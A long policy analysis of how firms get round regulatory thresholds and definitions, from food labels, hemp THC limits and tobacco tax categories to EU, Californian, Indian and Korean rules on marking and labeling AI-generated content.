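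The law already requires yogurts to be classed as solid or liquid, and the sugar limit depends on the class. Since 2019, a solid yogurt can contain up to 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams without a warning, while a liquid one can contain only 5 grams per 100 milliliters. Solid yogurts make up much of the 2021 cluster of products at 10 grams. Barahona and colleagues attribute this to yogurt being easy to reformulate, and they don't suggest that anyone changed a yogurt's classification to get the looser limit. Still, a firm could avoid a warning by having a yogurt classed as a solid instead of changing its recipe.

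### Trans fat by the serving

Since 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required nutrition labels to state trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Manufacturers list the amount per serving and round anything below 0.5 grams down to "0 g". Someone who eats four servings with 0.49 grams each has eaten 1.96 grams from a package labeled "0 g". The World Health Organization recommends staying below roughly 2.2 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet.

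Every label has to round somewhere, but this rounding can be exploited because the serving size affects the result. If an 18-gram cookie is 1.5% trans fat, one cookie contains 0.27 grams, which rounds to zero, and two contain 0.54 grams, which the label must show as 0.5. The FDA limits the choice of serving size by setting a reference amount for each type of food, which is 30 grams for cookies. But when a single piece weighs between half and two-thirds of the reference amount, manufacturers may count either one piece or two as a serving. An 18-gram cookie falls in that range, so the manufacturer can choose either serving without changing the recipe. Under the Chilean method, the result would be 1.5 grams per 100 grams regardless of serving size.

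The trans fat rule also led many manufacturers to stop using partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source of trans fat. The FDA dealt with most of what remained by restricting the oils themselves. In 2015 it determined that they were no longer generally recognized as safe, and from June 2018 manufacturers had to stop adding them to most foods.

### Hemp by dry weight

The 2018 US farm bill legalized hemp, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound, "on a dry weight basis". Congress was mainly thinking of a crop, but sellers applied the same percentage to finished products, which allowed them 3 milligrams of THC per gram of product.

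*Potency and safety analysis of hemp delta-9 products* (Johnson, Malone and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a 10-gram gummy can contain 30 milligrams of THC and still count as hemp. Edibles in states with legal cannabis, such as California and Colorado, usually have 5 or 10 milligrams per serving. A manufacturer can also lower the percentage by adding sugar and gelatin, without changing the dose or how intoxicated the customer gets. Ten milligrams in a 2-gram gummy is 0.5%, which makes it marijuana under federal law, but the same amount in a 4-gram gummy is 0.25%, which makes it hemp.

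Johnson and colleagues bought 53 such products from 48 brands and had an accredited laboratory test them. All but two were under the limit. The average serving contained about 10 milligrams of THC, and the strongest contained nearly 37. Johnson works for CBD Oracle, a publication that covers the industry. The sample left out sellers with poor customer ratings, so it may make the market look somewhat better than it is.

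The average hemp product in their sample contained 0.154% THC, about half of what the law allowed. Chilean manufacturers stopped just below their limit because removing more sugar would have cost them more. Hemp sellers had no such reason to stay close to theirs, since the weight of an ordinary gummy put the THC percentage well below it. A regulator who looked only for products bunched just under the limit would have found few and might have concluded that the rule was working.

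Drinks also raised the question of what to weigh. KFF Health News' *What Looks Like Pot, Acts Like Pot, but Is Legal Nearly Everywhere?* describes a St. Louis bar owner who sold a seltzer with 10 milligrams of THC and argued that this was less than 0.3% of the liquid's weight. Jonathan Miller of the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, replied that the percentage referred to the plant, not to a beverage. In Cannabis Business Times' *Delta 9 in edible hemp products*, the lawyer Rod Kight argued that the percentage applies to the weight of the product without its water.

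In a 355-gram can, 10 milligrams is about 0.003% of the total weight. If the drink is unsweetened and contains only a gram of dry matter, the same 10 milligrams is 1% by Kight's method, more than three times the limit. Adding 30 grams of sugar lowers that to about 0.03%, so a seller could make an illegal drink legal by sweetening it.

The farm bill also limited only one compound. Sellers could add any amount of delta-8 THC, a slightly weaker relative made from CBD, a non-intoxicating compound in hemp. They could also sell flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated.

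Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in a law signed on 12 November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), the 0.3% limit now covers total THC, including THCA. Finished products must also stay within 0.4 milligrams per container, counting THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects. Adding sugar to lower the THC percentage no longer helps, because the cap is an absolute amount. Reed (2026) calculates in *THC ban takes effect in days* that a 10-milligram drink has 25 times the permitted amount. The number of servings listed on the can makes no difference.

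Most of this was not yet in force in early December 2026. The exclusion of products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce took effect on 12 November. Congress had postponed the rest, including the 0.4-milligram cap, to 11 December. A bill introduced in November would raise the percentage to 1% and regulate the products instead.

The new cap applies per container, which the law defines as the innermost packaging that touches the product. A 30-milliliter bottle of CBD oil containing 0.9 milligrams of THC would be over the cap, but the same oil split into three 10-milliliter bottles, with 0.3 milligrams in each, would be under it. Splitting a mild oil this way would be cheap, but a 10-milligram dose would require 25 separately packed pieces, which few customers would want to unwrap. Sellers can therefore still exploit the new unit, but mostly for products that Congress had less reason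 to worry about. Congress also told the FDA to publish more information on what "container" means, and by late September the agency had missed that deadline by months.

### Monthly users in California

California's SB 942 covers providers of generative AI systems that have "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" and are publicly accessible in the state. These providers must embed marks, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool.

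The law's threshold is based on the number of people, but the definition does not specify whether they must be in California, which month matters, or whether someone who uses a phone and a laptop counts once or twice. The provider does the counting, since it has the server logs. AB 853, the 2025 amendment, is more precise about the large platforms it added, which qualify if they had more than two million *unique* monthly users during the preceding 12 months.

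Splitting a service might be a much cheaper way to avoid the duty than turning customers away to stay below a million users. A company with 1.6 million users could offer its image generator and its video generator as separate systems under separate names, with 800,000 users each, without changing what the software produces. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that these are two systems, especially if they share a model and a login. A developer could also supply its model to twenty small apps with 100,000 users each. Those users may all count as the developer's own, or each app may count as a separate system that is too small for the duty to apply. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, nobody has a complete count of its users.

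These are predictions from the law's wording. They matter because the number of users is a loose proxy. The threshold exempts small companies that would struggle with the cost, which is a sensible aim, but it counts the people who make content with a system rather than those who see it. A generator with 5,000 users can produce a fake video that ten million people watch.

### India's 10% label

In October 2025 India's government proposed an amendment to its *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules 2021* (2025) that would require services capable of creating or altering synthetic content to label it prominently. The label would have to cover at least 10% of the visual display or, for audio, come "during the initial ten percent of its duration".

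On a high-definition video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a label covering 10% of the frame would be a strip 108 pixels high across the full width. The service that makes the content would measure the strip. Software could apply it automatically, and anyone could check its size from a screenshot.

A reluctant service could have met the requirement without informing anyone. It could have printed the label in pale gray on a white background, since pale letters cover as much area as black ones. If "visual display" meant the whole screen, it could also have put the label in the empty bars above and below a picture, where the next person to share it would crop it off. The audio rule would have worked badly even for those who wanted to comply. Ten percent of an hour-long podcast is six minutes, but ten percent of a five-second voice clip is half a second, too short to say "this voice is AI-generated".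 Adding silence to the end of a recording would also have lengthened the period in which the notice could come.

The government dropped the minimum label size from the final rules, which it notified on 10 February 2026 according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* quotes the replacement requirement, that content be "clearly and prominently labelled". A large enough pale gray strip would have met the size requirement but probably fails the new one. But services no longer have a figure they can program into their software, and inspectors have to judge each label.

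### Whether anyone can measure a percentage of AI

None of the AI laws described so far sets a percentage of AI content above which a label is required. The idea of a threshold still comes up, often without a number. In January 2026, Sweden's official music chart excluded a popular song under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated. "Mainly" is hard to apply without some notion of more than half, and the rule does not define which quantity to measure.

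In a hypothetical case, a singer writes the words and melody of a three-minute song and records her voice on four tracks. An AI system arranges the song and plays the instruments on eight more tracks, which come in after 18 seconds and continue to the end. A chart admits only songs that are less than 50% AI.

| What the chart counts | AI share | A cheap change | New AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds in which AI is audible | 162 of 180 (90%) | Add 150 seconds of recorded applause | 162 of 330 (49%) |
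| Tracks in the mix | 8 of 12 (67%) | Merge the eight AI tracks into one | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Creative roles (words, melody, singing, arrangement, instruments) | 2 of 5 (40%) | None needed | |
| Working time | 10 minutes of 20 hours (under 1%) | None needed | |

All four measures are defensible, but they put the same song's AI share anywhere from under 1% to 90%. Adding applause lowers that share by increasing the total while the AI part stays the same, as extra gelatin lowers the THC percentage of a hemp gummy. Merging the tracks can also change the share, without changing the sound.

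A chart could limit padding by picking one measure and defining it tightly, perhaps by excluding applause. But a percentage also assumes that the human and AI contributions add up to a whole, as sugar and flour do in a cookie. If a reporter writes an article in Spanish and an AI system translates it into English, the software chose every English word, while every fact and argument is the reporter's. An answer of 100% AI makes sense for the wording, and an answer close to zero makes sense for the facts and arguments, but 50% would describe neither.

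A more promising measure for text is to keep the AI draft and count how many of its words remain in the final version. If a reporter replaces 330 words of a 600-word draft, the AI share is 45%. Two people with both versions would get the same figure. But swapping "said" for "stated" lowers the share as much as correcting the result of a council vote, so a paraphrasing tool could bring it below any limit in seconds.

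A percentage rule would rest mostly on what creators report about themselves, because only the publisher has the draft. A food inspector in Chile can send a box of cereal to a laboratory, but a finished article doesn't show how many of its words came from a machine. Detection software doesn't solve this problem, because a score of 80% may mean that AI probably wrote the text or that four-fifths of the sentences look machine-written, depending on the product.

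Pictures complicate measurement further. Imagine that our newspaper illustrates a reporter's 900-word article on the town council with a realistic AI image of the mayor accepting an envelope of cash. The page is 0% AI by word count, 50% by number of items (one text and one picture), and over 99% by file size, because a picture takes up far more storage than text. The image would deceive readers just as much if the reporter wrote another 900 words. Article 50 avoids this problem by treating the image and the text separately, so the picture needs its deepfake label however long the article is. But measuring the AI share of the picture itself can raise the same problem. If AI added only the envelope to a real photograph, the envelope may take up 2% of the pixels even though it is what makes the picture false.

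Percentages work better when what is being measured consists of separate pieces and someone keeps a record of them. A film editor can tell from the project files that AI generated nine of a film's 90 minutes. A streaming service can report that 3,000 of the 10,000 songs uploaded in a day came entirely from AI systems, and no single artist gains much by shifting that total. Even so, someone has to classify each piece before anyone can count them. For example, they have to decide whether a shot counts as AI-generated if AI only removed a stray microphone from it.

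## Definitions that turn on name, technology or actor

When a rule has no numerical threshold, a firm can escape it by changing whatever the definition depends on, sometimes just the name on the packet. The clearest evidence comes from the American tobacco industry, where Congress taxed two nearly identical products at very different rates and the Treasury recorded how much of each left the factory every month.

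### Pipe tobacco and large cigars

Until April 2009, roll-your-own cigarette tobacco and pipe tobacco carried the same federal tax, $1.10 a pound. The rate on roll-your-own then rose to $24.78, in line with factory-made cigarettes, while the rate on pipe tobacco rose only to $2.83.

The tax code defined pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco by their "appearance, type, packaging, or labeling". Tobacco counted as pipe tobacco if these made it suitable for a pipe and consumers were likely to buy it for one, and as roll-your-own if they suggested use in cigarettes. The code named no physical feature that separated the two, such as moisture or the width of the cut, and nobody had needed one for tax purposes while the rates were equal.

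The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012) compares monthly sales before and after the change.

| Product | Federal tax from April 2009 | Sales in January 2009 | Sales in September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $24.78 per pound | About 2 million pounds | 315,000 pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | $2.83 per pound | About 240,000 pounds | Over 3 million pounds |
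| Small cigars | $50.33 per thousand | About 430 million | 60 million |
| Large cigars | 52.75% of the maker's or importer's price, up to $402.60 per thousand | 411 million | Over 1 billion |

Industry and nongovernmental representatives told GAO that most of the shift from roll-your-own to pipe tobacco came from people rolling cigarettes with pipe tobacco, which saved them almost $9 in federal tax on a carton of 200. GAO approached 15 pipe tobacco manufacturers, and the three that agreed to talk had all switched from roll-your-own to stay competitive. One had changed the cut but acknowledged that there was no real difference between the two products. A representative of another knew of no difference except the tax rate. One pipe tobacco label carried the letters "MRD" to suggest Marlboro Red.

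In the crossing model, L was $21.95 a pound and c was roughly the price of a new bag.

The Treasury first regulated the packaging. From June 2009, it required the words "pipe tobacco" wherever a pipe tobacco's brand name appeared and barred packaging that suggested any other use. Manufacturers could comply by changing the packaging, and the shift continued. In 2010 the Treasury asked for comments on a physical standard, but companies disagreed about what it should be. Some pointed out that if the standard required a wide cut, customers could grind the tobacco finer with a kitchen appliance. The Treasury had issued no such standard by March 2012, and GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) still describes the definitions as lacking any distinguishing physical characteristic.

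The cigar definitions did have a physical test, but it was easy to meet. A cigar is large if a thousand of them weigh more than three pounds. A manufacturer whose cigars weighed 2.9 pounds per thousand could make them large by adding about a twentieth of a gram of tobacco to each. If it charged $50 per thousand, the tax per thousand would fall from $50.33 to $26.38. Manufacturers could use the same machines and pack the tobacco more tightly. Some also renamed their "small cigars" as "filtered cigars" and kept much the same packaging. The heavier cigars were still close substitutes for cigarettes, which was why Congress had raised the tax on small cigars.

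GAO estimated that the two shifts cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011, after allowing for smokers whom higher prices would have deterred. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. The 2025 report found that by fiscal year 2024, roll-your-own had fallen from 78% to 5% of the combined market for loose smoking tobacco, and large cigars had risen from half of all cigars to 98%. Taxing pipe tobacco at the higher rate would raise an estimated $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion over five years. GAO first suggested in 2012 that Congress consider equal rates, but Congress had not acted as of July 2025.

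The tax may not explain the whole shift. From June 2009 the FDA regulated roll-your-own tobacco but not pipe tobacco or cigars, so the lower-taxed products were also exempt from its limits on flavors and distribution. Experts who spoke to GAO still considered the tax gap the main reason for the move to pipe tobacco.

The size of the tobacco shift doesn't predict how much AI content publishers will move out of a labeled category, because a label differs from a tax. The tax gap was a known sum on every pound of tobacco, while the burden of an AI label is uncertain. Smokers also wanted the renamed product because it was cheaper, and they knew what they were buying. Readers gain nothing when a publisher moves AI text out of the labeled category, and they usually can't tell that it has happened.

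The cost of switching categories matters for AI labeling too. If a definition depends on how the seller presents a product, a firm can escape it for the cost of presenting the product differently. The European Commission places product descriptions outside Article 50's text-labeling duty, but not if they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, so a publisher could not avoid the duty just by calling a buying guide a "product description". A shift among publishers would be harder to see than one among tobacco companies, because tobacco companies had to report their volumes by category and Article 50 requires no such count.

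### Nicotine from another source

Congress defined another tobacco category by origin. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 covered products "made or derived from tobacco", and manufacturers need the FDA's authorization before they sell a new one. *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* (Jordt, Jabba and colleagues, 2023) reports that Puff Bar, a popular vaping company, began selling disposable e-cigarettes with synthetic nicotine in February 2021. The company claimed that the laws on tobacco-derived nicotine did not apply to them, although their addictive ingredient was still nicotine.

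Congress extended the definition in March 2022 to products "containing nicotine from any source". FDA (2022) reported that more than 200 companies had submitted nearly a million applications for such products by mid-May, which suggests how much the old definition had left out.

Eighteen months after the new wording took effect, American vape shops were selling Spree Bar, which its maker advertised as exempt from FDA authorization. It contained 6-methyl nicotine, a molecule that differs from nicotine by one small group of atoms. Jordt and colleagues tested three flavors and found a chemical signal matching 6-methyl nicotine but none matching nicotine. The company wrote that its ingredient "produces the same sensation as nicotine" and might also be addictive. In a trial described in another manufacturer's patent, users found 6-methyl nicotine as satisfying as nicotine at a third of the concentration.

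The Act doesn't define "nicotine" in scientific terms, so the FDA could decide that the word includes this close relative and defend that view in court. Jordt and colleagues suggest the agency could also treat the substance as a drug, because the legal definition of a drug includes non-food articles meant to affect the body's functions. That definition would be much harder to design around, since few people would buy a vape that had no effect on them. The FDA has so far regulated nicotine analogues neither as tobacco products nor as drugs, according to the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organization.

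The newest products no longer contain tobacco leaf either. Jabba, Caceres and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nicotine Analogue, Nicotine and CBD in US-marketed “Tobacco-Free” Cigarettes*, found 6-methyl nicotine in a brand of cigarette whose filler appears to be hemp, along with about seven micrograms of ordinary nicotine per cigarette, roughly a thousandth of the amount in a Newport. The 2022 wording sets no minimum amount of nicotine, so on a literal reading that trace could bring the cigarette back under the Act.

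"Made with AI" is also a definition by origin. For nicotine, the tobacco plant was only a proxy for an addictive product. Some people want to know whether content came from AI for its own sake, while others care mainly because they don't want to be deceived. The EU's definition of a deepfake requires both an AI origin and a misleading appearance.

### What counts as a deepfake

The AI Act limits deepfakes to images, audio and video that an AI system has generated or manipulated. The European Commission breaks the rest of the definition into four criteria, all of which the content must meet:

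1. It appreciably resembles its subject, which means a high level of similarity but not an exact copy.
2. The subject is "existing".
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entities" are animals and other living things.
4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

Suppose our newspaper wants to run a realistic AI picture of a local politician taking a bribe, without a label. It could have the software invent a politician who looks like nobody in particular, which is as easy as copying a real face. On a literal reading of "existing", the picture would then show no existing person, although it might still resemble an existing place, such as the town hall.

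The Commission avoids this result by reading the word broadly. Under its reading, the subject need only resemble something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality". That covers the invented politician but not dragons or elephants driving cars, because these defy nature and have no potential to mislead.

This reading suits the rule's purpose, since a fictional politician can deceive voters about their council as well as a real one can. But it fits awkwardly with the first criterion, because the Commission wants deployers to apply it by objectively comparing the content with its subject, and an invented person gives them nothing to compare the content with. A publisher fighting a fine could also argue that legislators would have written "realistic" if they had meant it, and the Court of Justice might agree.

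Adding something impossible to the picture probably wouldn't help the newspaper avoid the deepfake definition. The Commission's example of an image that is not a deepfake is a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which nobody would take for a photograph. If the newspaper added a small dragon outside the window as the mayor pocketed the cash, some readers would still believe that the mayor took the money. The Commission also assesses content as a whole.

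The fourth criterion lists "authentic" and "truthful" as alternatives, so a truthful video can still meet it. Suppose the council bans cameras and the newspaper makes an AI video in which the mayor speaks the exact words in the minutes. The video needs a label if viewers would mistake it for a real recording, even if the newspaper didn't intend to deceive anyone. The deepfake rule would not apply to a transcript of the same words, because the definition doesn't cover text.

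Whether content appears authentic also depends on who sees it. Deployers must consider the whole audience they can reasonably foresee, including children or older people who might be easier to fool, but not people who might see the content only because third parties share it. The newspaper could therefore argue that an image needs a label on its home page but not in a subscribers' newsletter about AI fakes, whose readers expect every picture to be false. A subscriber might then post the unlabeled image somewhere viewers don't expect it to be false.

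### What needs no mark

The provider's marking duty is broader than the deepfake rule because it covers text and applies whether or not anyone might be misled. However, the European Commission excludes output that people are not meant to perceive, interpret or act on, including source code, very short outputs, messages between machines and intermediate steps in a production process. The hard cases below are hypothetical.

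The exclusion for source code also covers markup languages and comments that form an integral part of the code. Web pages are written in a markup language, HTML, so if someone asks an AI system for a complete news page, the output is technically code with an article inside it. A regulator would probably want the article marked, since people read it, but a provider that switched off its text watermark whenever its system wrote code would leave it unmarked.

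The Commission gives examples of short outputs, such as single words and image captions, but no maximum length. "Mayor takes cash from developer" could be an AI-written caption under a genuine photograph of a handshake. The caption needs no mark, and five words could hardly carry a reliable watermark. The newspaper might still have to label it, because the duty to label text exempts short texts only if they don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. A publisher that wanted to avoid marking could also try to generate a long article in caption-sized pieces and join them. The provider would then have to mark the text only if the whole article, rather than each piece, counts as the output.

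Messages between machines are exempt only if nobody ever sees them. Suppose one AI agent summarizes a council meeting and sends the text to a program that posts it online. The summary needs a mark because people will read it, but the agent's provider may not know they will when the text leaves its system. The provider could mark everything to be safe. If it instead sold an unmarked service "for machine use only", any customer could connect that service to a website.

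Film, game and advertising studios benefit most from the exclusion for intermediate steps, under which only the final output needs a mark. The Commission also says that a 3D mesh, the digital framework of an object, needs no mark, and that rendering a frame is simple data processing outside the duty. A studio could use an AI system to build a mesh of a mayor, then use ordinary rendering software to turn it into a realistic picture. Read separately, the Commission's statements about meshes and rendering seem to leave both the mesh and the picture unmarked. The Commission could reply that the duty applies to the final form of an AI-generated asset, which here is the picture. But the program that produced the picture is not an AI system, so it is unclear who would have to add the mark.

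The studio would probably still have to label the picture as a deepfake. It would not have to label it if an artist had built the mesh by hand, no matter how convincing the result.

### Fakes made without AI

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to society, and Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so. The provision describes this content in almost the same words as the AI Act's definition of a deepfake but does not mention AI. The European Commission confirms that the provision covers content made with any tool.

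The table applies both provisions to a false picture of the mayor taking cash, assuming that the newspaper made or commissioned the picture and that a very large platform displays it. The last two rows contain interpretations of the wording that no court has tested.

| How the newspaper got the picture | AI Act, Article 50(4) | Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI image generator made it | Covered | Covered |
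| An editor combined two photographs by hand | Not covered | Covered |
| A photographer staged it with a lookalike | Not covered | Unclear |
| It is an unaltered photograph of a charity collection, with a false caption | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The second row corresponds to synthetic nicotine. The newspaper changes how it makes the picture, but readers are still deceived. If the rule applied regardless of the tool used, the newspaper would have no reason to switch.

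Article 35(1)(k) is weaker in other respects. It appears in a list of measures that platforms may adopt, so it doesn't oblige them to label every such picture, and it doesn't cover the newspaper's own website. A technology-neutral rule is also harder to apply. Under Article 50, an inspector can start by checking whether an AI system made or altered the picture, and a mark may show that it did. If the tool doesn't matter, marks from AI systems won't reveal handmade fakes, and someone has to judge whether each retouched photograph misleads people. The label would also have to change, since "made with AI" would be false for a picture that an editor had put together by hand.

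Article 50 covers only AI, and how much that weakens it depends on what it costs to make fakes without AI. A website that wants fifty false pictures a day is unlikely to pay an editor to make them by hand, but someone who needs a single forged photograph the week before an election can cheaply hire one for an evening.

### Who the duty binds

The marking duty in Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems, not developers of AI models. A model is the trained network that generates the output, while a system is something people can use, such as an app built around the model. A company that publishes only an image model for download has no marking duty, though the European Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. Whoever turns the model into an app under their own name becomes the provider. The duty still applies to a complete system released under an open-source license,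 but not to free components that aren't systems themselves.

A developer could therefore avoid the duty by releasing its model without an interface. The duty would then fall on everyone who built an app with it, including small firms that may not know how to add a watermark. App builders can rely on the developer's built-in marks, but they remain responsible if those marks don't meet the legal standard. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) advises them to get warranties and evidence from the developer. It is less clear how much a developer must add before a model becomes a system. Publishing a model with a short script for typing in requests would be a borderline case.

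The labeling duty falls on the deployer. According to the Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. This gives the client a reason not to ask how the agency works, but the agency must then label the advertisement instead.

The duty could disappear altogether if our newspaper bought its council summaries from an outside news agency. If the agency decided on its own to write them with AI, it would be the deployer and would have to take proportionate steps to make sure readers saw the label, for example through its contract with the newspaper. But if the newspaper removed the label, Article 50 might not apply to the newspaper, because a business that only distributes other people's content, as a social network does, is not a deployer. The newspaper would lose this protection if it controlled how the agency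 used AI, as it would with a freelancer working under its instructions.

Social networks can still come under Article 50 through their own use of AI. A network with its own image generator can be a provider that must mark the generator's output, and it is a deployer when it uses AI for its own marketing. If someone makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on the network, neither that person nor the network has to label it.

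South Korea's AI Basic Act places the labeling duty on "AI business operators", which develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Those who receive such a product or service are "users" and have no labeling duty, even if they use it for business. On that wording, a Korean newspaper that wrote its council summaries with another company's AI tool would be a user and could publish them without a label. If it added a "summarize this" button for readers, it would be offering an AI service and would probably become an operator, so it could then have a labeling duty. In Europe, adding the same button might remove a newspaper's labeling duty.

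## Words of degree: "standard editing", "AI-modified" and "natural"

Many labeling rules contain words such as "minor", "substantially" or "natural". These words have clear cases at both ends and a disputed range in between, so a company can't aim just below an exact threshold as Chile's cereal makers did. But the company selling a product usually decides, before it goes on sale, whether it needs the label. The company can choose the reading that suits it and learn later, if ever, whether a court agrees.

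The publisher's choice of reading depends largely on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a law requires a label on articles that AI has "substantially" written, and lawyers expect a court to set the threshold somewhere between an AI share of 40% and 60%, with every point in that range equally likely. Labeling an article costs the publisher €100. An inspector checks one in five unlabeled articles, and the penalty is €600 for each one that should have had a label. For an article at 50%, the average penalty for leaving the label off is 0.5 × 0.2 × €600, or €60, so the publisher leaves it off. It does the same for every article up to about 57%, where the average penalty reaches €100. If the penalty were €2,000, the publisher would label everything above 45%, including many articles that a court might have exempted.

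A vague word can produce too few labels or too many, and a change in enforcement can change which products need a label even if the wording stays the same.

### "Natural" food

The FDA has never given "natural" a binding definition. Under an informal policy restated in 1993, a food is natural if nothing artificial or synthetic has been added to it that people would not normally expect in that food. The policy doesn't cover pesticides or processes such as pasteurization. In 2015 the agency asked the public whether it should define the word. It received more than 7,000 comments but did not issue a rule.

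Even the agency found its policy hard to apply. In April 2008 an FDA official said that high-fructose corn syrup was not natural, because manufacturers used a synthetic agent to make it. The corn refiners replied that the agent never touched the syrup in their process. In July the same official wrote that the FDA would not object to the word "natural" on products containing syrup made that way, although the syrup itself had not changed since April.

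Food companies want to put the word "natural" on their packages, so they benefit from a definition that includes more products. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that foods with a "natural" claim accounted for about 16% of retail food spending in 2018. In a 2014 survey by Consumer Reports, about two-thirds of respondents thought that "natural" on a processed food meant no artificial ingredients, no pesticides and no genetically modified organisms. The FDA's policy supports only the first of these, and only in part.

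Because "natural" had no official definition to enforce, customers sued under state consumer protection laws. PepsiCo agreed in 2013 to pay $9 million over "all natural" claims on its Naked juices, and Kellogg agreed in 2014 to pay $5 million over similar claims on its Kashi products. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Both companies could comply by removing words from the package without changing the recipe.

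Slemrod expects rulings to eventually clarify an unclear boundary, after which products cluster next to it. That did not happen with "natural", partly because a settlement ends a case without a ruling. The next company to print the word on a granola bar still didn't know what it legally meant, although it knew roughly what a lawsuit might cost.

### Light green and dark green funds

European investment funds went through something similar on a larger scale, and in their case there are counts of how many changed class. The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which took effect in March 2021, sorts funds into classes known by their article numbers. According to Morningstar's *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates*, Article 8 funds "promote environmental or social characteristics", while Article 9 funds must have a "sustainable investment objective". All other funds fall under Article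 6. Fund managers choose the class themselves, and soon began to advertise Article 8 funds as "light green" and Article 9 funds as "dark green".

The regulation defines a sustainable investment as one that contributes to an environmental or social objective without significantly harming another, in a company with good governance. It gives no figure for how large the contribution must be. It was also unclear at first how much of an Article 9 fund had to consist of such investments. The EU's markets regulator settled this in 2022. According to *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023*, a report on Morningstar's fund data, the regulator specified that these funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging.

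The table uses Morningstar's counts, as EFAMA, the European fund industry's association, reported them.

| Move | Third quarter of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, from Article 6 to Article 8 | 315 funds | 85 funds |
| Down, from Article 9 to Article 8 | 41 funds | 307 funds |

The 307 funds that left Article 9 in the fourth quarter of 2022 held €175 billion, or 40% of the category's assets, according to *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). Funds Europe reports that managers downgraded another €99 billion in January. Only 20 funds moved from Article 8 to Article 9 in the fourth quarter.

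Article 8 therefore gained 400 funds from the class below and 348 from the class above in six months. Its entry requirement was the vaguest of the three, since a fund can "promote" a characteristic in many ways. Managers could move up to it if they wanted some green credentials, or down to it if they worried they had claimed too much.

The downgrades mostly changed the funds' class, not their investments. Funds Europe attributes them to index funds that track two kinds of EU climate benchmark, and Portfolio Adviser's *Passives’ Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up* reports that the share of Article 9 assets in index funds fell from 24% to 5% in the quarter. An index fund buys whatever its index contains, so if the manager kept the index, the downgrade did not change which shares investors owned.

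This was relabeling, but it may have made the dark green class more accurate. In November 2022 the Dutch investigative outlets Follow the Money and Investico, working with other European newsrooms, examined 838 Article 9 funds and found that nearly half were invested in fossil fuels or aviation. Funds Europe also cites the data company Matter, which found that Article 9 exchange-traded funds were likely to disappoint investors because too many of their holdings conflicted with the UN's development goals. Neither finding proves that the managers broke the rules, because the rules left the meaning of "sustainable" so open.

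Managers may also have downgraded more funds than they needed to. In April 2023 the European Commission stated that funds passively tracking the two climate benchmarks automatically qualified as having a sustainable objective, so many of the downgraded funds could have kept their classification. Sustainable Investor's *Significant Article 9 Downgrade in Q4 2022* describes "huge confusion in the market" about the classes. This fits the example with the €2,000 penalty, in which a publisher who fears a heavy fine gives up a category it might have kept.

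In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the classes with three categories called "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics". At least 70% of a fund's portfolio would have to follow the strategy its category describes, and each category would exclude certain companies, such as tobacco producers. Managers would still have some freedom to decide which investments count toward the 70%.

### Edits that need no mark

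For AI content, the most important words of degree are in Article 50(2), which requires AI providers to mark what their systems produce. It has two exceptions for editing, one for systems that assist with "standard editing" and one for systems that do not "substantially" alter the user's input or its meaning.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example through small improvements to grammar, quality or format, without generating anything new. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". For the second exception, the Commission calls an alteration substantial if the system has manipulated the material "significantly", which replaces one word of degree with another. It then asks for a case-by-case assessment and gives most of its practical guidance through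 examples.

| Type of edit | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording text | Grammar, spelling and minor polishing | Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Converting text or speech | Translation, transcription | Summary |
| Light and color | Minor corrections, turning a black-and-white picture into a color one | Extreme changes that alter the message, changing a person's skin color |
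| Objects and background | Deleting or obscuring a background, removing dust spots | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Faces | Blurring a face, removing red-eye | Replacing a face or changing it substantially |

The examples in some of these pairs can overlap. Software that colors a black-and-white portrait has to choose the person's skin color, because the original has only shades of gray. Converting the portrait to color needs no mark, but altering someone's skin color does. If the software gives a dark-skinned councilor from 1962 a pale face, a provider could cite the color conversion example and a regulator could cite the skin color one.

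The Commission's wording on style is also inconsistent. In its general explanation, a material change goes beyond standard editing if it affects meaning, style *or* intent, but in its example, the paraphrasing that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning. If an AI system turns a reporter's dry account of a council vote into breezy prose with the same facts in the same order, the result seems to need a mark under the general explanation but not under the example, so a provider that wants to mark less text will prefer the example's wording.

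Translation is exempt. This makes sense if the mark is meant to warn people that a machine may have changed the message, because a good translation preserves the message. But a bad translation could reverse the result of the council vote, and the example doesn't distinguish between good and bad translations.

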